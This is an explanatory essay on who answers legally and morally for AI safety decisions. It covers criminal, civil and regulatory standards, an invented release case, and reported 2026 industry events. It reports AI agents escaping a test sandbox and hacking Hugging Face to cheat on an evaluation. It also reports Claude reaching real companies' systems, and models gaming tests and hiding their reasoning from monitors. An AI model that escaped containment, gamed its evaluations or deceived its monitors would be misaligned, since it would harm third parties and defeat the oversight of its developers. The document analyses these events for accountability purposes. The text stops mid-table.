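# Who answers for safety decisions at AI companies: the accountability of executives and firms

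## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an AI safety decision?

Holding someone accountable for an AI safety decision means making them explain it to someone who can impose a consequence for it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make such decisions before each release when they choose how long to test a model, which internal warnings to act on and when to let customers use it. Much of the harm from a bad decision may fall on people who had no say in it. Courts, regulators, company boards and the public can all hold someone accountable, but they need different proof and do not always hold the same person responsible. A prosecutor may have to show what a chief executive knew, while a regulator may only have to show that the company skipped a required test.

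Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its safety decisions to investors in its 2026 share-offering prospectus. The company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that the company also has to divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety.

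### Five kinds of accountability

| Kind | Who imposes it | What they must show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Anyone: victims, staff, the public | Nothing formal | Lost trust and reputation |
| Criminal guilt | A court, after a prosecutor brings charges | A prohibited act and usually a culpable mental state, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison or a fine for a person, a fine for a company |
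| Civil liability | A court, after an injured party sues | Usually a lack of reasonable care that caused the injury, on the balance of probabilities | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages |
| Regulatory penalty | A government agency, or a court at its request | Breach of a rule, often without any injury | Fines, orders to change or stop a practice |
| Dismissal | The board, for an executive; usually shareholders, for a director | Often nothing beyond lost confidence | Loss of office |

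Moral blame is the broadest form of accountability and has the least formal procedure. People can blame executives and firms for decisions that broke no law, and can do so based on allegations that no court has tested.

Criminal guilt is at the other end. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes two cases in which prosecutors considered holding a manufacturer responsible for a dangerous product. In Indiana, they charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that Ford's executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. In Tempe, Arizona, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. They charged the backup driver, who investigators found had been distracted by a streaming device.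 No one who had approved either product went to prison, though two cases are too few to establish a rule. The guide adds that generative AI poses a particular difficulty, because most ordinary criminal statutes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, and the unpredictability of these models arguably shields the people who build them.

Civil liability requires less. Everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that this duty already binds frontier developers. In one of their examples, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse, and within months a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of damage. The company is plausibly liable,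 although the victims would have to trace their losses through the worm and the model to the company's lack of care. Courts often excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but the industry's public warnings weaken that defense, since a developer that has acknowledged a danger will struggle to call it unforeseeable.

Most viable civil claims settle before judgment. A settlement compensates the victim, but it usually leaves open whether anyone was at fault, so the defendant can pay without having to explain the decision.

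A regulator can fine a company for omitting a required precaution even if the model turns out to be harmless. The violation can also matter in a later lawsuit, because courts treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

Dismissal is potentially the quickest of the five, though it doesn't compensate anyone. Under the Delaware Code, which governs many large American companies, the bylaws or the board set officers' terms, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove directors with or without cause. How much power this gives an investor depends on who holds the votes. At Anthropic, a single share controlled by the seven co-founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with five financially disinterested trustees will choose the majority of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of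 Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An outside investor who objects to a release can sell their shares but has little power to remove the person who ordered it.

### The executive, the board and the company

Three parties can answer for a release: the executive who ordered it, the board of directors that supervises the executive, and the company. The company can answer because of separate corporate personality, the principle that a company is a legal person distinct from its owners and managers. It owns its own property, owes its own debts, and can commit crimes. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, includes corporations in its definition of "person" where relevant. Separate rules, known as rules of attribution, determine whose knowledge counts as the company's.

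Because a company is a separate legal person, its shareholders generally do not owe its debts. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, they are personally liable for those debts only if the company's charter says so or because of their own conduct. This principle does not give executives general immunity for wrongs they personally commit. Claimants still have a reason to pursue the company, which has more money, and when they do sue an executive by name, two further arrangements often result in the company paying.

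The first is indemnification, in which a company covers the legal costs and liabilities of the people who act for it. When an outsider sues a director or officer, or a prosecutor brings charges, section 145 of the Delaware Code lets the company pay the legal fees and any judgment, fine or settlement. The director or officer must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct served the company's interests, or at least did not oppose them. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. These conditions are looser than they look, because a conviction does not by itself create a presumption that the person failed them, and directors who are not parties to the case may decide by majority vote whether a current director or officer met them. The company can also pay legal bills as they arrive if the director or officer promises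 to repay the money if found not to qualify.

The rules are stricter when shareholders sue a director on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. The company may then cover legal expenses but cannot pay the judgment, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains. The company's charter may also free directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law. Officers can get similar protection, but not in suits by the company or on its behalf. *Indemnification and Advancement Provisions* (1992) quotes a federal appeals court that called litigation "an occupational hazard for corporate directors" that they can often shift to the corporation.

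The second arrangement is directors' and officers' insurance, which Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) defines as covering liability for wrongful acts by a company's leaders in running the business. National Law Review's *Nvidia's Insurance Blind Spot* divides it into three parts. Side A pays for individual leaders when the company is legally or financially unable to indemnify them. Side B reimburses the company when it does indemnify them, and Side C covers the company itself in securities claims. More than 80% of public companies in a 2018 survey bought all three. Delaware law lets a company buy insurance even against liabilities it could not lawfully indemnify, so a policy can cover a derivative suit judgment that the company itself is not allowed to pay.

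For AI developers, this protection is becoming less certain. Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026) describes proposed exclusions in directors' policies for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", which could leave a company that works mainly on AI with almost no cover. Fenwick, a law firm, sees insurers narrowing AI cover separately in each type of policy, sometimes through revised definitions that a buyer could miss. Underwriters now also ask for evaluation results and other evidence of how a company governs its AI. David Halbreich, an insurance lawyer interviewed by Help Net Security, warns that an insurer can later treat such answers as warranties and use them to deny a claim. A developer that promised its insurer a programme of tests and then cut it short could therefore lose its cover when it makes a claim.

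The sums insured are also small. Carrier Management (2025) relayed a press report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a captive, an insurer that a business owns to cover its own risks. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the chief executive of one AI insurer said of cover in the billions for the largest developers that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

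In an ordinary lawsuit, the company often pays, sometimes with an insurer's help, and the executive who made the decision may pay nothing. In a catastrophe, the company may run out of money, leaving victims to bear the remaining losses. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that damages cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent harm larger than everything it owns. But no company or insurer can go to prison or lose a job in an executive's place.

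### The ladder of mental states

Criminal law, and to a lesser extent civil law, grades a decision by what was in the decision-maker's mind. From most to least culpable, the rungs are:

1. Purpose: the person wants the harm to happen and acts to bring it about.
2. Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the act will cause the harm, whether or not he wants it.
3. Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and runs it anyway.
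4. Negligence: the person fails to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not he noticed the risk.
5. Strict liability: the person answers for the harm without proof of fault or of any mental state.

The first four come from the Model Penal Code. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the code's drafters wanted legislatures to stop using words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. Proof of a higher rung also satisfies any lower one. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the code requires at least recklessness by default, so carelessness alone is not enough. Even where negligence is enough for a crime, the text that UMKC School of Law reproduces requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, which is more than a civil claimant has to prove. The code largely confines strict liability, which it calls absolute liability,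 to minor violations and to offences in other statutes whose drafters plainly intended it. In civil law, strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing frontier AI could conceivably be added to these activities, but courts are reluctant to lengthen the list.

An executive who releases a risky model almost never wants a disaster and is almost never certain of one. Most of the argument is therefore about recklessness, negligence and strict liability, and especially about the line between the first two. That line depends on whether the executive was aware of the risk, so a memo in the chief executive's inbox can be the evidence that makes a release reckless rather than negligent.

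### An invented case

A fictional frontier developer has a model ready for release. The head of its safety team estimates a 1% chance that the model will contribute to an incident that kills 10,000 people. Four more weeks of tests and fixes would halve that chance and cost the company $500 million. A rival launches next week, and the chief executive releases the model now.

A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is an average of 100 deaths, and the delay would reduce that average to 50. The company would be paying $10 million per expected death prevented. The delay would save the company money only if it expected to owe more than $10 million in damages per death. At that rate, damages for 10,000 deaths would total $100 billion, more than 300 times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover.

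In 99 releases out of 100, nobody dies, so there are no claimants and no homicide to prosecute, and the chief executive appears to have judged well. A regulator or a board could still act in those 99 cases, but only if it learned of the decision.

If the disaster happens, the victims must show that the extra four weeks would probably have prevented it. The safety lead estimated that the delay would remove only half the risk, so on that estimate alone the chance that it would have saved them is exactly 50%, just short of "more likely than not". They would need further evidence, for instance that the tests would have found the flaw that caused the deaths.

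The case has three versions. The model, the danger and the release date are the same in each.

In version A, the chief executive reads the estimate and goes ahead with the release anyway. She was clearly aware of the risk, so the dispute is over whether taking it was unjustifiable, which recklessness also requires.

In version B she cancels the study that would have produced the estimate, so no document contains the 1% figure and she can truthfully deny having seen it. A prosecutor would have to prove either wilful blindness, meaning that she already believed the danger was probably real and avoided confirming it, or recklessness based on what she did know.

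In version C, three teams each hold part of the evidence. One has found that the model can give dangerous help, another that users can get round its safeguards, and a third that people are already trying to do so. Each finding looks tolerable alone. Nobody combines them, and the chief executive approves the release without having been warned. If there is fault, much of it may lie in how the company was organised, and there may be no one person with a guilty mind.

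Under strict liability, a company that caused the deaths owes the victims the same in all three versions. A test of awareness is hardest on the chief executive in version A, even though only her company finished the study and gave the result to the person making the decision.

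## What have AI executives known and decided about catastrophic risks?

The leaders of the largest AI developers have warned publicly of catastrophe since at least 2023, which shows that they knew of the danger in general. It is much harder to show what any of them knew when making a particular decision, and the evidence varies in quality. Companies and executives have admitted some facts. Outside investigators with access to company records have documented others, and journalists have reported more, often from anonymous sources. Some claims are still only allegations by critics.

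### What leaders have said about the danger

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence public statement with other executives and researchers. They called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The New Atlantis discussed the statement alongside a 2022 survey of experts, whose median answer was a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and would die out or permanently lose power as a result. It described Altman as optimistic that the problem could be solved. By signing, he acknowledged that the danger was real, but the statement contains no probability or reference to any model or decision.

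In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that if existing trends held for only another year or two, developers would probably build the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought political institutions were moving far too slowly to keep up.

Amodei gave his most detailed warning in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. He said this had sped up sharply since the summer. His second was a July incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take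 over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

In the same essay he wrote that building AI "too fast is reckless". He was using the word in its everyday sense and was not accusing his own company. A lawyer would probably be more interested in the rest of the essay, where he describes how a disaster could happen, how soon, and how much damage it could do, and accepts that his company has had related failures. If something similar happened at Anthropic, he could hardly claim that the possibility had never occurred to him. A prosecutor would still need to connect that general awareness to the model or test that caused the harm.

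In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that the risk is fixed, like the odds in a roll of dice. If he is right, an executive who estimates the probability of catastrophe is partly predicting how well they will do their own job, and a disaster would be harder to dismiss as bad luck.

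Amodei also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

Other leaders endorsed the September essay. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News'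 *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These endorsements are evidence that rival executives took the danger seriously in late 2026, though supporting a slowdown does not commit anyone to a date or a limit.

Employees have given stronger warnings than their leaders. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before the September essay, and Alberto credits his resignation and public post with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. Researchers at the company had warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

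In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They worried that rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to game the tests, and that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning and gave explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

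Some of these employees also feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the original article neither named the employees nor included any executive's reply to that allegation. An Anthropic spokesperson responded to the wider concerns by saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The report is good evidence that warnings were circulating inside both companies, but much weaker evidence about any one executive, because it doesn't establish who received which warning.

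### Decisions that critics call shortcuts

In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised "20 percent of the compute we've secured to date" to a safety team called Superalignment. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The team studied problems such as how a weaker AI model could control a stronger one. The evidence that OpenAI broke the promise comes from journalists' sources. According to Fortune (2024), its sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for compute beyond its budget. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to the magazine's requests for comment.

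The New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026, after a year-and-a-half investigation. Fortune (2026) noted that the article raised questions about Altman's trustworthiness on AI safety and other matters. *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) relays the magazine's findings that the team received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute and that Murati said the pledged 20% had "never been realistic". Meyer, a former chief technologist at a US consumer regulator, goes further than the magazine and alleges that the pledge misled investors while OpenAI was raising money.

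The two percentages may be shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by 2023, but the reported figure is a share of the company's compute at an unstated date. If the total had since grown tenfold, 2% of it would equal the promised 20%, and if it had grown twentyfold, 1% would. The refused requests and Murati's reported remark are better evidence of a broken promise, because neither depends on which total is used. They also suggest that at least some senior people knew the team had less compute than it had been promised. They do not show what the team would have discovered with more compute, or that OpenAI released a more dangerous model because of the shortage.

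In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Amodei later gave an assurance that the company would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This is a weaker commitment because it depends on what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot check.

Critics also say that developers leave too little time for testing. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days to study a model before release instead of the weeks they used to get. Testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't run large evaluations in the time they have. The complaint was about the industry in general. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay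 on their good side".

A short test is a safety shortcut only if someone chose to shorten it to save time or money, and some limits on testing have other causes. Models now score so highly on many existing tests that the results are little help in judging how dangerous they are. Models also cheat more often and increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Harder tests are expensive. The head of one testing company said that a single unpublished software flaw, which he would need for a realistic hacking test, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. To hold an executive responsible for a rushed evaluation, an investigator would want more direct evidence, such as a tester's request for another two weeks and the reply.

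In one reported case, staff did raise a specific warning, though about a single user and not a catastrophe. A person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allegedly killed eight people in a school shooting in 2026 after exchanging messages with ChatGPT. Meyer cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's systems had flagged the account and that alarmed employees had recommended intervening. The company decided not to. Meyer doesn't identify who made that decision or how senior they were, and both facts would matter a great deal in a case against an executive.

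### Intrusions during safety tests

The Hugging Face break-in began as an internal safety evaluation at OpenAI. The company was testing agents with reduced safeguards when they escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and reached the open internet. They then hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company to try to cheat on the test (Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). An investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

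OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in its report on 26 August. The report described agents that exploited flaws in how they were scored, persisted with apparently impossible tasks and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI has admitted the intrusion, and others have documented it independently. It remains uncertain how much responsibility the people who ran the test should bear.

OpenAI's staff, not the agents, decided to reduce the safeguards and built the sandbox. Reducing safeguards can be reasonable in a hacking evaluation, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But it makes the sandbox more important, since fewer protections remain if the agents get out. Slabe does not say who approved the arrangement or whether anyone had warned them that it might fail.

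According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and it noticed only after the break-in. On this account, OpenAI's leaders did not ignore this earlier warning sign, because nobody had seen it. That makes negligence a more natural charge than recklessness, and the charge would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have monitored its agents' communications.

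After the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and disclosed three intrusions it had previously missed. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had reached the systems of three real companies. Anthropic said the test environments had not been sealed "due to a misunderstanding". Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

Anthropic's disclosure counts both for and against it. The company had failed to check that its tests were isolated and had missed the consequences, but it then looked for failures that outsiders might never have discovered. That search also created evidence against the company. The chief executive in version B of the invented case did the opposite when she cancelled her study.

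The break-ins also show that executives' decisions about training and internal testing matter, as well as their decisions about release. None of these intrusions required a release, though much of the debate about AI safety concerns when to release a model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote on X that a badly aligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests, Axios reported. An executive might delay a launch for months and still approve an unsafe experiment. After July 2026 it also became much harder for a developer to say that it could not have foreseen such an escape. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

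### Decisions to slow down

Executives have also accepted delays for the sake of safety. Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. He wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches human intentions. He said that no actual or suspected security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

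The delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by then. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones. UA.News reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to security, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic expected to recover some of the lost time.

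Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a year with even a complete six-week halt would still include 46 weeks of progress at double speed. That equals 92 weeks at the old speed, or about 77% more progress than the company would previously have made in a full year. This rough calculation suggests that the delay offset only a small part of the acceleration.

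Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable. Reuters pointed out that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. He said that even a short wait would stop a new model from immediately working on its successor, and that Anthropic might lengthen the wait. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to choose a shorter period, since a company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals. But a claimant could use Amodei's recommendation as evidence that he knew a longer wait was advisable.

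Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reported. The company had raised $81 billion in a record share offering and listed on 19 November, and its shares had briefly fallen below the offer price the following week. The rise gives some reason to doubt that every safety delay immediately lowers a developer's value, but a single day's trading can't show that investors welcomed the delay, because other news and the earlier fall may explain it.

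OpenAI also paused training during 2026 and shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and Altman committed the company to admitting independent evaluators. A company's past delays do not excuse a later shortcut, but they show that its executives had the power to stop, which makes it harder for them to blame competition when they decide to go ahead.

### What companies acknowledge in public

The executives who speak most about catastrophe are not typical of executives at large companies. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. An AI model classified passages from the documents, and human reviewers checked the results. They then compared the risks companies acknowledged with ratings from 272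 experts of how severe each risk was and how responsible different kinds of company were for addressing it.

The companies that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values. The 100 largest companies as a whole said little about most of the risks that experts rated most severe:

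| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| False information | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% |
| Power centralization | 0% |

"Competitive dynamics" means racing to build or release AI at the expense of safety, which is the pressure most likely to lead to safety shortcuts. None of the 100 companies in the sample, which included Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, acknowledged it. Amodei discusses the danger of a race to the bottom in his essays, but the sample did not include Anthropic or OpenAI because neither was publicly traded when the researchers drew it in December 2025.

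Saeri and colleagues measured what companies published, and a company may know about a risk, and even manage it well, without mentioning it publicly. General-purpose developers acknowledged an average of 8.1 out of 24 risks, compared with 2.9 across the top 100 companies. Companies have a legal reason to say little, since claimants can use a company's warnings against it. If courts relied mainly on public statements to establish what executives knew, Amodei would be easier to blame than a rival who had the same worries and kept quiet.

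### What outsiders cannot see

Most of the public evidence about safety decisions comes from the companies that made them. Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Even a report that describes every test a company ran can omit a test it cancelled.

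Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could fill some of these gaps. Amodei promised them "employee-like access", and METR has already used its access to Anthropic's data and staff to reach findings that outsiders could not have reached alone. However, thezvi argues that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also alleges that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California law while keeping a separate one that it treats as its real policy.

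Legal reporting duties also leave gaps. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but the reports are not public. Slabe cites two legal writers who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI on repairing the damage, so there was no lawsuit between them in which a court could order OpenAI to hand over its internal messages.

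Those messages would help show whether an executive took a known risk or had never been warned. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator would want to know who approved the reduced safeguards, what they had been told about the sandbox, and whether anyone had asked for more time to secure it.

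## When is it reckless to run a small risk of catastrophe?

A person who runs a small risk of catastrophe is reckless if they know the risk is substantial and have no good enough reason to take it. Whether a 1% chance is substantial depends on how much harm could follow, and courts have given little guidance on probabilities that low. In version A of the invented case, the chief executive read an estimate of a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and released the model anyway. On those figures, her decision was probably negligent, but recklessness is harder to prove.

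### The Model Penal Code test

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation (text reproduced by UMKC School of Law). At least 24 states had definitions based on the Code's, according to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report No. 2* (2017), though most states that borrow from the Code change some of the wording.

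Conscious disregard means that the person knew of the risk and went ahead. Defendants rarely admit this, but juries can infer it from a defendant's training and experience. The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000) gives the example of a former army machine-gunner, who could be presumed to know what a gun can do. Jurors may also consider what a reasonable person would have realised, but only as evidence of what the defendant did realise. A chief executive who did not see a risk was therefore not reckless, even if the risk was obvious.

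The Code does not make clear exactly what the person must know. According to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, the usual reading is that she must know the risk is substantial but need not agree that it is unjustifiable. The jury decides whether the risk was justified, so a chief executive can't escape conviction merely by sincerely believing that the world needs her model.

To decide whether someone was reckless, jurors weigh the risk against the purpose of the conduct. In the standard example, a surgeon is not reckless for performing an operation with a 75% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it.

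The commission suggests that jurors judge whether a deviation was gross by considering how serious and likely the harm was, why the person ran the risk, and whether anything outside the person's control made it harder to act responsibly. Alaska's courts also count any precautions the person took, which would help an executive who had tested a model for months before skipping the last four weeks of testing. These factors don't give jurors a formula, and the Code's reporter conceded in 1955 that the jury "must evaluate the conduct and determine whether it should be condemned", as quoted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*.

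### Can a 1% risk be substantial?

In 1997 Nathan Hall, a former ski racer, lost control on a run at Vail and killed another skier, Allen Cobb. A county court dismissed the manslaughter charge, and a district court upheld the dismissal because it thought Hall's skiing was less than 50% likely to kill anyone. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a risk can be substantial at odds well below 50% if the possible harm is great enough. For example, pointing a revolver with one bullet in it at someone's head and pulling the trigger creates a substantial risk of death, even though the chance is only one in six.

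By that reasoning, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths should qualify easily. Pulling the trigger once causes an average of one-sixth of a death, while releasing the model causes an average of 100, or 600 times as many. The court also sent Hall's case to trial even though a detective testified that he knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain in 11 years.

The court warned against describing dangerous conduct too generally. Installing a heater is normally safe, but a Connecticut installer created a substantial risk of a fatal fire when he wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit and took other shortcuts. Similarly, a jury in version A would have to consider the risk of releasing this particular model, with this estimate of the danger and four weeks of work left undone, rather than the risk of releasing AI models in general.

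Even so, *Hall* gives only limited support for prosecuting someone over a 1% risk. The lowest probability the court mentions is one in six, almost 17 times as high. The person with the revolver also has no good reason to pull the trigger, while a chief executive can point to customers who want her product. According to the Code's commentary, a smaller risk may be enough when there is no pretence of a justification, which suggests that it may not be enough when there is one.

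*Hall* was also a preliminary ruling. The judges had to view the evidence in the prosecution's favour, and they decided only that Hall should stand trial. He was eventually convicted of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide and sentenced to 90 days in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*.

Letting the size of a harm make up for low odds creates another problem. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to eight deaths on average. If only that average mattered, a jury would have to treat the chance as seriously as eight certain deaths. Courts may eventually need to set a minimum probability, but a minimum anywhere near one in six would excuse gambles that could kill thousands of people.

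### English law and gross negligence

English law defines recklessness more simply. In *R v G* (2003), two boys set fire to newspapers outside a shop, and the fire spread, causing more than £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions. It held that a person is reckless about a result if he acts knowing it might happen and, given what he knows, it is "unreasonable to take the risk", as quoted in E-Law Resources' *R v G & R*. The judges thought it "neither moral nor just" to convict someone for failing to notice a danger that another person would have noticed, according to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*.

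This test doesn't require the risk to be substantial or the decision to be a gross deviation. In version A, the chief executive knew of a risk, so the only question would be whether taking it was unreasonable. Australian federal law is closer to the American test because it requires awareness of a substantial risk (Victorian Law Reform Commission, *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*).

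*R v G* concerned damage to property. After a death, English prosecutors would be more likely to charge gross negligence manslaughter, which does not require that the defendant was aware of the risk. Under *R v Adomako* (1994), they must show that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the breach caused the death, and that it was bad enough for a jury to consider it criminal. They must also show that a reasonable person could have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death.

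In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal applied that last requirement strictly. An optometrist had failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly, and he later died of a condition that a proper examination would have revealed. The court quashed her conviction because the risk had to be obvious from what she knew at the time. A chief executive who cancelled a safety study might try the same argument.

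| Test | Must the person know of the risk? | How large must the risk be? | How bad must the decision be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code recklessness | Yes | Substantial | Unjustifiable and a gross deviation |
| *R v G* recklessness | Yes | Any risk | Unreasonable |
| Model Penal Code negligence | No | Substantial | Unjustifiable and a gross deviation |
| English gross negligence manslaughter | No | Serious and obvious risk of death | Bad enough to be criminal |
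| Civil negligence | No | Foreseeable | Unreasonable |

Lawyers disagree about whether to punish people for risks they did not notice. Open Casebook warns that doing so could be unjust. According to *Criminal Homicide*, the Code's drafters reserved manslaughter for people who consciously disregard a risk. They still allowed some punishment for negligence, because the threat of it gives people another reason to think before they act.

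### What is a four-week delay worth?

Civil negligence is the easiest standard to apply to version A, because it has a well-known formula. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L), or B < P × L. When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, the right comparison is between its burden and the expected harm it prevents.

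In version A, the delay would halve the 1% risk and so prevent an average of 50 deaths. Suppose that preventing a death is worth $13 million:

0.5% × 10,000 deaths × $13 million = $650 million

The delay would cost $500 million, so releasing the model now is negligent. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Value of the harm prevented | Is release negligent at a cost of $500 million? |
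|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $650 million | Yes |
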